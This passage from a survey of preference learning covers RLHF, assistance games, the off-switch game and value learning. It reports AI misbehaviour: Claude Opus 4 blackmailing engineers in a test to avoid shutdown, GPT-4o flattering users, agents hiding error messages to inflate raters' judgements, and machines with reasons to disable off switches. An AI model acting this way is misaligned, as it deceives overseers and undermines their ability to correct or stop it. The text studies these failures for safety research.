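Like the classifier in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment, the reward model must be updated as the agent's behavior changes, or the agent may learn shortcuts that the model wrongly scores highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. Their agents learned behaviors whose reward functions are hard to write, such as a backflip, from about an hour of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

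With a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's answers drift too far from the original model's, which makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model directly, without training a separate reward model, so that the answers people chose become more likely and the ones they rejected less likely.

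This kind of training can make small quirks in a reward conspicuous in a model's behaviour. In 2026, after its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures, OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured such language and filtered words for these creatures out of its training data.

### What developers now use

Human judgements are now one of several inputs to training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025) explained that the company starts with written principles, its Model Spec, and teaches models to apply them using signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. An update that month gave too much weight to short-term feedback. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update after three days.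 A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, which is weak evidence that the answer was good for them.

Anthropic has used AI feedback since 2023. Its original method had its model, Claude, criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles called a constitution. In the reinforcement learning that followed, an AI system compared outputs and used the principles to choose the more harmless one, and people supplied no data about harmlessness. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles, and Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

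*Teaching Claude why* gives one reason for relying less on ordinary RLHF. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the alignment training was human feedback on chats without tools. This worked for chatbots but not for agents. In a test with a fictional dilemma, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. Training a model on examples in which it resisted similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic's current training combines documents about the constitution, thoughtful answers to hard questions and a wide variety of environments. It may still include user feedback, according to the October model summaries (Anthropic, 2026).

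OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation and says no single method can teach everything in it.

When a model replaces human raters and judges answers against a written document, its judgements still depend on people, because people write the principles and the model has usually already learned from human preferences. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had a reasoning model rank answers according to its Model Spec, and warned that earlier training on preference data had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

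### Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations as choices

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue that comparisons, demonstrations and corrections are all evidence from the same kind of choice. In each case, a person picks an option from a set, and the Boltzmann formula gives the probability that they pick each one. To interpret the choice, a machine needs to know what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for.

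In a comparison, the options are the two clips, and each stands for itself. In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop chooses among all possible pushes, and the push stands for the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the arm's new position. Someone who switches the robot off chooses to have it stop where it is rather than carry on. Even "good" or "bad" can be treated as a choice, if it means that the robot did better or worse than the person expected.

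A machine can combine all this evidence in one Bayesian calculation. But it may be wrong about what the options were, like the observer who didn't know that the salmon had sold out. For example, if a robot keeps scratching the floor and nobody switches it off, it may infer that the owner approves when the owner is asleep and couldn't have switched it off.

A learning system knows which options a rater compared, but it can still misinterpret what those options represented to the rater. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choice as a judgment of what a system did, although raters can judge only what they believe it did.

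### Raters who see only part of what happened

If raters see everything, follow the Bradley-Terry formula and all want the same things, unlimited comparisons between whole sequences of events reveal the difference in total reward between any two of them. That is enough to find the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examined what happens when raters don't see everything. Their rater sees an observation, o, such as a log file, and estimates its value by considering each sequence of events, s, that might have produced it:

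V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o, and G(s) is the total reward of s. The rater chooses between two observations by the Boltzmann formula, using V in place of the true rewards.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a rater values a failed installation at −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent hides it, because a hidden fault is harder to fix. She values an agent not attempting the installation at 0. She compares two logs from failed installations, one that shows the error and one that is empty because the agent hid it. Given an empty log, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent didn't try and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The empty log is then worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 to her, compared with −5 for the other.

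If β is 1, she chooses the silent log about 99% of the time. A standard reward model therefore scores hiding the failure 4.4 higher than showing it, although by her own values hiding it is 1 worse. She would prefer the log with the error only if she were more than 83% sure that the silent log hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a learned policy makes raters overestimate its results more than the best policy does and also looks better to them. The definition doesn't require intent. A second fault is overjustification, in which a system gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its results. For example, an agent might print long logs that a rater would rather not read, because the rater would take a short log to mean the agent had done nothing. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work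 and leaves no time to discuss next steps.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) examines learning from human comparisons when raters see only part of what happens. It proves a result for cases where the same events always produce the same observation. If the policy that looks best to raters is not the best one, it must have at least one of two faults relative to the best policy: it leads raters to overestimate its performance more, or it performs worse in order to make raters underestimate it less. The result also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO).

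Real people have made similar mistakes when evaluating AI. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

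A system that can predict what raters will miss has more ways to earn reward like this. Training on people's judgements can therefore reward a system for understanding people without making it act in their interests.

### Modelling what the rater believed

Lang and Forré propose interpreting an evaluator's feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. If an evaluator approved while believing that the hand was holding the ball, a machine that accounts for this belief can treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator values grasping the ball, rather than placing the hand in front of it.

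This model represents a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present, rather than as a probability distribution. A rater of code might consider whether it works and whether it has a security flaw. Suppose she values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −3. Two programs work but have a security flaw, and she notices only the first program's flaw. She gives the first program a score of 2 − 3 = −1 and the second a score of 2.

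A machine that has information about both flaws but ignores her beliefs would find two similar programs with very different scores. It might average the scores to 0.5 and conclude that flawed code is slightly good. A machine that correctly models what she noticed can explain both scores exactly and recover the penalty of 3. If she had noticed neither flaw, her scores would contain no information about how much she minds them, so even a machine with a perfect model of her beliefs couldn't infer the penalty.

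Lang and colleagues tested a similar approach in four simulated installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them. A version given the simulated rater's exact beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck. In that task and the one it failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had turned error messages off, so the rater's choices couldn't show how she valued each case.

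No developer knows a real rater's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the model of those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, provided the exact beliefs would have been enough to determine the reward. Lang and Forré suggest, but haven't tested, building the belief model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots, because its internal features may already contain the concepts people use. If this works, the system would have a dedicated part for connecting feedback to beliefs, but its knowledge of what people notice would come from general training.

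### Raters who want different things

RLHF usually combines the judgements of many people into one reward function. Suppose raters choose between two answers, A and B, and never make a mistake about their own preferences:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 5 | B |
| Average value | 0.6 | 2.0 | |

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula sets its reward higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A model trained to maximise this reward learns to give answer A, although B is worth more than three times as much on average.

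More comparisons wouldn't help, because the raters would make exactly the same choices if the minority valued B at 0.5 instead of 5, even though B's average value would then be only 0.2 and A would be better. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone when something that affects people's choices is missing from the data. They call the missing information hidden context, which in this example is the group each rater belongs to.

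Mistakes can reveal how strongly people feel. If both groups chose by the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, because they care little, while the minority would almost always pick B. B would then win 56% of comparisons. But the option with the higher average value doesn't always win. If the majority valued A at 3, A would win 57% of comparisons even though B would still have the higher average, 2.0 to 1.8.

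Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly improves most users' experience but badly hurts students who need the money.

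Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters see every pair of answers equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a total of 1.4, so B comes first even though most raters prefer A.

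The majority could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's total to 0.8 and make A win. Raters who know how a company will use their answers may have a reason to misreport their preferences. A method based on average values would instead give people a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

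Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The best version of the new method did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer near the bottom of its range. Without scoring answers this way, the new method preferred the harmful response 32% of the time, so the improvement came from avoiding answers with uncertain values. The cautious version was 66% accurate at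 judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of a set of prompts. About 80% of the time, they agreed with the model that applied the Spec. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and lets users personalise its models.

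Personalisation can avoid merging people's preferences when an answer affects only the person who asked. A chatbot that knew students' incomes could mention Pell Grants to those who need them. But personalisation can't settle a disagreement over whether to help someone write political propaganda, because the answer also affects whoever reads the propaganda.

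## Assistance games, in which a machine learns preferences while helping

An assistance game rewards a machine according to what the person it is helping really wants. The machine doesn't know at the start what that is and has to learn it while they work together. Unlike RLHF, which rewards a system for results that look good to people, an assistance game gives the machine nothing to gain by making a bad result look good.

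### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave assistance games their standard form, which researchers also call CIRL. It turns Russell's three principles into a game with two players, a person (H) and a machine (R). The game consists of:

- the possible states of the world, s, and the actions each player can take, a_H and a_R
- the transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on both players' actions
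- a parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants
- a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same payoff
- the probability of each starting state and each θ, P₀(s, θ)
- a discount factor, γ.

Only the person observes θ. Both players know P₀, and at each step both see the state of the world and each other's actions. The machine never sees its reward directly and has to infer it from the person's behaviour.

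Throughout an assistance game, the machine's objective is for the person to get what she wants. It doesn't adopt her desires as its own. For example, her behaviour in the morning may reveal that she wants coffee, and a household robot should then learn to make her coffee, not to want some itself. The designers supply the machine's objective, so the game doesn't show that a machine that understands people will serve them.

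### Why people teach and machines ask

Most IRL methods assume that people behave as they would if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that behaving this way isn't always the best strategy for someone a machine will learn from.

In their example, a person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

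Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, act as if it were 0.25, the average of that range, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The robot learns less when she makes two staples because that doesn't show how slight her preference is. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

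Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. The expert demonstration went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A deliberately instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots performed better after learning from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was good but not perfect. If it assumed perfection, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher had no way to show the robot which one was correct.

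The shared payoff also gives the machine a reason to ask questions and determines when it should, so nobody has to program a separate rule for that. The machine in the earlier example was 60% sure that Ben's rewards were 10 for anchovies and 2 for tuna, rather than the reverse, so it chose sardines, worth 7 to him either way. If it asks and Ben answers correctly, it can get him a fish worth 10, so the answer is worth 3. It should ask if the interruption lowers Ben's reward by 1, but not if it lowers it by 4. If it were 95% sure that he preferred anchovies, buying them would be worth 9.6 on average, and an answer would add only 0.4.

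### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small assistance game to study when a machine would leave its off switch alone. The machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to the person, which means it tells her its plan and lets her either allow the action or switch the machine off.

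Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the person with equal probability, and she knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. If the machine defers and she judges correctly, she allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The machine's incentive to defer is the difference between this and its next best option:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

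U is the value of the action to the person, and π(U) is the probability that she allows it. Here Δ is 5 − 1 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the action could be good or bad and the machine assigns some probability to both. The machine lets her switch it off because it uses her decision as information about what she wants. If something random, such as lightning, pressed the switch, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

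People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. Each extra percentage point of error lowers that value by 0.09, so once she errs more than about 44% of the time, deferring is worth less than the 1 the machine would get by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a version of the Boltzmann formula instead of a fixed error rate, so the person in their model errs less often when more is at stake.

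### When deference fades

The incentive to defer shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. The table shows the average value of each option in the same example.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

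If the person errs 20% of the time, the machine stops deferring once it is about 76% sure that the action is good. When it is 95% sure, it defers only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time.

This is sometimes what people would want. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a machine can also be certain and wrong. Suppose a programming error leaves the −8 outcome out of the machine's prior. The machine is then certain that the action is worth 10, and if its model allows for human error, it will treat any attempt to switch it off as a mistake, even if the action's true value is −8. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors like this remove the machine's incentive to obey shutdown commands.

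One reply is to make machines less certain of what people want, but a machine that is too uncertain can't choose useful actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when there were more actions to choose from. Designers therefore need to give the machine an accurate prior, but they want an off switch partly because they might get the prior wrong.

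A machine with another source of information may also have a reason to disable the switch. If it could find out for itself whether the action was good, without reducing its payoff, it would get 5 by disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding, compared with 3.2 by relying on a person who errs 20% of the time. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a CIRL machine will shut down when a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of these, that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what the person has observed, are each unlikely to hold all the time.

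Carey recommends systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of utilities designed to guarantee corrigibility, meaning that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off. Its proof for a single decision applies to an off-switch game in which the players see only part of the situation. With this approach, a machine's obedience to the off switch doesn't have to depend on uncertainty about what people want.

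### The cost of solving the game

Finding the best pair of strategies takes a great deal of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to planning for a single agent that can't see everything. But each step of the plan has to specify what the person would do for every possible θ. With five actions and 20 possible values of θ, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, options at each step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. Even so, solving the remaining planning problem was too slow for most practical uses.

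*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for an assistance game that is repeated many times and in which the person's preferences may change between rounds. With these algorithms, the players earn in the long run at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve many problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

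The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and typical games may allow much better results. However, it assumes that the person also follows an algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after each round. It also doesn't cover preferences that change in response to what the assistant does.

### AssistanceZero

Most earlier experiments involved about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house from blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, following a plan that only the person can see. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns them both a point, and each mistake loses them a point. Some help, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the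 plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly from its rewards. Early in training, the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The best of the many PPO versions they tried built 7% of the house.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go better than any human. A neural network that remembers what has happened so far has four outputs:

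- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is
- how much reward to expect from the current position
- which type of block the plan probably has in each place
- what the person will probably do next.

A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. Training then adjusts the network to predict better and to favour the actions the search chose. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or remove from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training.

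The outputs that predict the plan and the person's next action are dedicated structures that seem to have helped, but prediction alone wasn't enough. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the best version of PPO to predict the plan as well, the share it built fell from 7% to 3%. The advantage probably came from planning with the predictions during training. We also can't tell from one game whether a more general method would catch up with enough training.

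Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembled that of language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict a person's next action without seeing the plan. The other started with the same training, then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. All three worked with a more realistic simulated person.

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
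|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

They did not test RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

Sixteen people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

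These results show that a machine can infer a complicated goal while helping someone achieve it. But the participants had a plan to follow, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The researchers also used the true plans to calculate rewards during training, and developers have no such record of everything a person cares about.

### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in a similar way. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. But the assistant would learn to satisfy the written description, so the method would work only as well as the description and the judge.

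Researchers have begun to train assistants along these lines. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) took goals from real chatbot conversations, gave them to simulated users and rewarded assistants for achieving them. Simulated users differ from real ones, so an assistant can learn habits that help only in simulation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which assistants performed better after training with simulators fine-tuned for the role than after training with language models that were only told to act as users.

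Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the theory without any further training. Before each reply, their program, REVOIR:

1. has a language model propose several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation
2. simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result
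3. asks the best question if the expected improvement is worth the user's time, and otherwise acts.

In one test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no information about. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, since a correction also supplies information. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to think.

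The users were language models in both tests, so the results don't show how well REVOIR would interpret real people. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer would be useful only in combination with the answer to another.

### Modelling the person's strategy

Like IRL, an assistance game requires a model of how people choose their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models in a building game. Those that only maximised reward, one of which was approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people did. Models that imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and needed only 18 recorded sessions from five people. This result is encouraging for narrow tasks, but people's behaviour varies far more outside such a game.

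A machine also needs to recognise when someone is teaching it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) imagine a person and a robot building one of two shapes, A or B, out of blocks. At a certain point, a person working alone would always put the next block at the side if building A, but would be equally likely to put it at the side or on top if building B.

Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially assigns a 70% probability to B. She puts a block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL treats this move as twice as likely if she wants A, so its probability for A rises from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. B is still more probable, so the robot finishes B. A block on top would have raised the probability of B, so neither move can correct the robot. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wrong shape is above two-thirds.

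A robot that expects her to teach can avoid this. It reasons that if she had wanted B, she would have put the block on top, because that would have made her goal obvious. Since she put it at the side, the robot concludes that she wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this reasoning finds the best strategies in one step for a certain class of games. Critics of such methods worry that the robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that responds more strongly to what people do still gives them more control over the result. A person could also say which shape she wants, but their example doesn't allow this.

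### People who are still learning what they want

In the standard game, the person knows θ, but people often discover what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A robot sees each choice and can replace it with another. The person then sees the reward, but the robot doesn't.

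Suppose Ben has tried tuna and liked it, but has never tried sardines, which he would like more. A robot that assumes he knows his own tastes will keep buying tuna, and he will never find out that he prefers sardines. Chan and colleagues proved that if a person is still learning what they like, a robot that always picks the person's most frequent choice can get stuck on the wrong option forever.

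In one test, simulated people chose among four options for 50 rounds, earning a reward of 0 or 1 each time. One kind of learner usually picked whatever had worked best so far. A robot that modelled this correctly increased the total reward by about 2.1. A robot that assumed the learner already knew the best option and sometimes chose another by mistake reduced it by about 4.0. The same assumption made the robot's help worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner.

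In a version where the robot could act first, it learned to help in three stages. It tried the options so the person could experience them, then let the person choose, and finally picked the option that seemed best based on those choices.

Learners who did better alone weren't always easier to help. A learner who repeats an option after a reward and switches after a failure does poorly alone, because they keep leaving good options after bad luck. But the robot can infer from each choice whether the last one was rewarded. With the robot's help, these learners' total reward was only 3.5 below what they would have earned by always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 shortfall of the best strategy without help.

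The robot still needed a reasonable model of how the person learned, and some wrong models did harm. One model worked fairly widely. A robot trained to help people who usually pick whatever has worked best so far also helped the other three kinds of learner who had room to improve. Chan and colleagues didn't test any of this on real people, who may not learn like any of the five kinds.

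## From preferences to values

A reward function ranks outcomes but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. Suppose Ben chooses tuna over anchovies because a friend coming to dinner can't stand anchovies. A machine that has learned only that Ben prefers tuna will go on buying it after the friend cancels. More data about Ben's shopping might eventually show that his choice depends on his guest, but it would never show what he thinks of something he has not had to make a choice about.

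### Attitudes that people never get to show

De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than they can ever show that they care about. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but has never had a chance to show it by running from one. A machine could be right about every attitude a person has expressed and still be wrong about all the others.

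The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A program that picks the next song only needs to predict someone's taste in music, which Spotify can do from people with similar tastes. A machine that could cause or prevent a new kind of catastrophe would need to predict how people would feel about it, with no similar cases to learn from.

People routinely infer what strangers want from widely shared values. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and almost everyone values health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should also infer values from other values, as well as from actions.

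De Font-Reaulx uses "value" for how good or bad a person would judge an outcome to be overall, and gives this formula for it:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person cares about outcome o for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes, x, that o affects. Impact is the difference that o makes to their expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

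The probabilities are the person's own. Suppose Miriam thinks that a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.1. Having flu is worth −10 to her, and not having it is worth 0. With the vaccine, her expected value is 0.1 × (−10) = −1. Without it, her expected value is 0.4 × (−10) = −4. The impact is −1 − (−4) = 3, so if she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 3 to her. If it also gives her a sore arm, which is worth −0.5 to her, the vaccine is worth 2.5.

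The formula's probabilities should describe what the vaccine would cause, since vaccinated people may also catch less flu because they are more careful. If the −10 already accounts for missed work, the sum shouldn't count it again as a separate outcome.

A machine can use the formula in both directions. If it knows that Miriam dreads flu and trusts the vaccine, it can predict that she will want the vaccine. If it sees her get vaccinated, it can infer that she probably dreads flu, and then predict that she will avoid a coughing colleague. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might treat vaccination as rewarding in itself, like the student's revision. Under the formula, the vaccine's value would fall to zero if flu died out.

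Inferring a person's reason from their action is less certain than predicting their action from a reason. Miriam might get vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insists. The machine therefore has to weigh several possible reasons, as in inverse planning. De Font-Reaulx reports no test of how well this would work.

### Where one value doesn't follow from another

De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's observation that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. Every chain of reasons ends in something a person cares about for its own sake, and the formula can't supply these basic values. Someone may want tigers to survive long after her own death, and a machine couldn't work this out from her health or career.

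De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure and rejects the common claim that they are irreducibly complex. The structure makes many values predictable, but the argument doesn't show that the basic values are few or simple, and a machine still has to learn them some other way.

Conflicts between values are also difficult. A scorpion in the bedroom is bad for nearly everything a person cares about, so a machine can predict that it is unwelcome without learning which of those things matters most. But a new painkiller might cut a patient's chance of severe pain from 0.8 to 0.2 while raising the chance of a foggy mind from 0 to 0.5. If severe pain is worth −10, the relief is worth 6. If a foggy mind is worth −8, the drug's total value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it is worth −16, the total is 6 − 8 = −2. A machine that has learned that the patient dislikes both pain and fog therefore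 can't predict whether the patient would want the drug without also learning how much each one matters.

### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn what each value means in a particular setting, as a function that scores, for instance, how sustainable a route is. They then learn a person's value system, which is the weight that person gives to each value. ValuePlanner's agent also had weights, but its designers chose them to guide the agent's own behavior, whereas these weights describe somebody else.

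In one example, a route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the centre totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The traveller therefore takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to them and the centre is more efficient. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that the traveller cares more about sustainability than efficiency.

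Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons between sequences of actions to learn what each value means, because watching someone always choose the most comfortable route doesn't show which of the other routes is more comfortable. Each comparison includes a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. They then use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights on these values that best explain a person's behaviour.

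They tested this on two simulations. In one, firefighters balanced professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against "proximity", meaning saving lives at all costs. The method recovered the weights they gave these values to within 0.002. In the other, travellers crossed part of Shanghai's road network and cared to different degrees about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method learned the meanings of these values almost perfectly and reproduced the travellers' routes, but it got some of the weights wrong. One traveller gave the three values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447.

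The error arose because faster roads also tended to save fuel. In the simulation, the learned model still correctly predicted 95% of this traveller's preferences between random pairs of routes, but the error could matter on roads where speed and fuel economy conflict.

These simulations were also easier than real life. The simulated people acted only on the listed values, the method had access to their complete policies rather than a sample of their behaviour, and the comparisons contained exact numbers that real people could only estimate.

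A follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, deals with people who agree on what values mean but weigh them differently. The algorithm puts each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's preferences, then adjusts the weights and meanings to fit. It also learns a way of acting for each group, and people compare examples of the behaviour it has learned so far.

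They tested it with 15 simulated firefighters and with 28 simulated car users who cared about safety, comfort and reaching their destination. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted people's overall preferences, and how often it correctly judged which of two car journeys was more comfortable.

| Method | Firefighters' preferences | Car users' preferences | Meaning of comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
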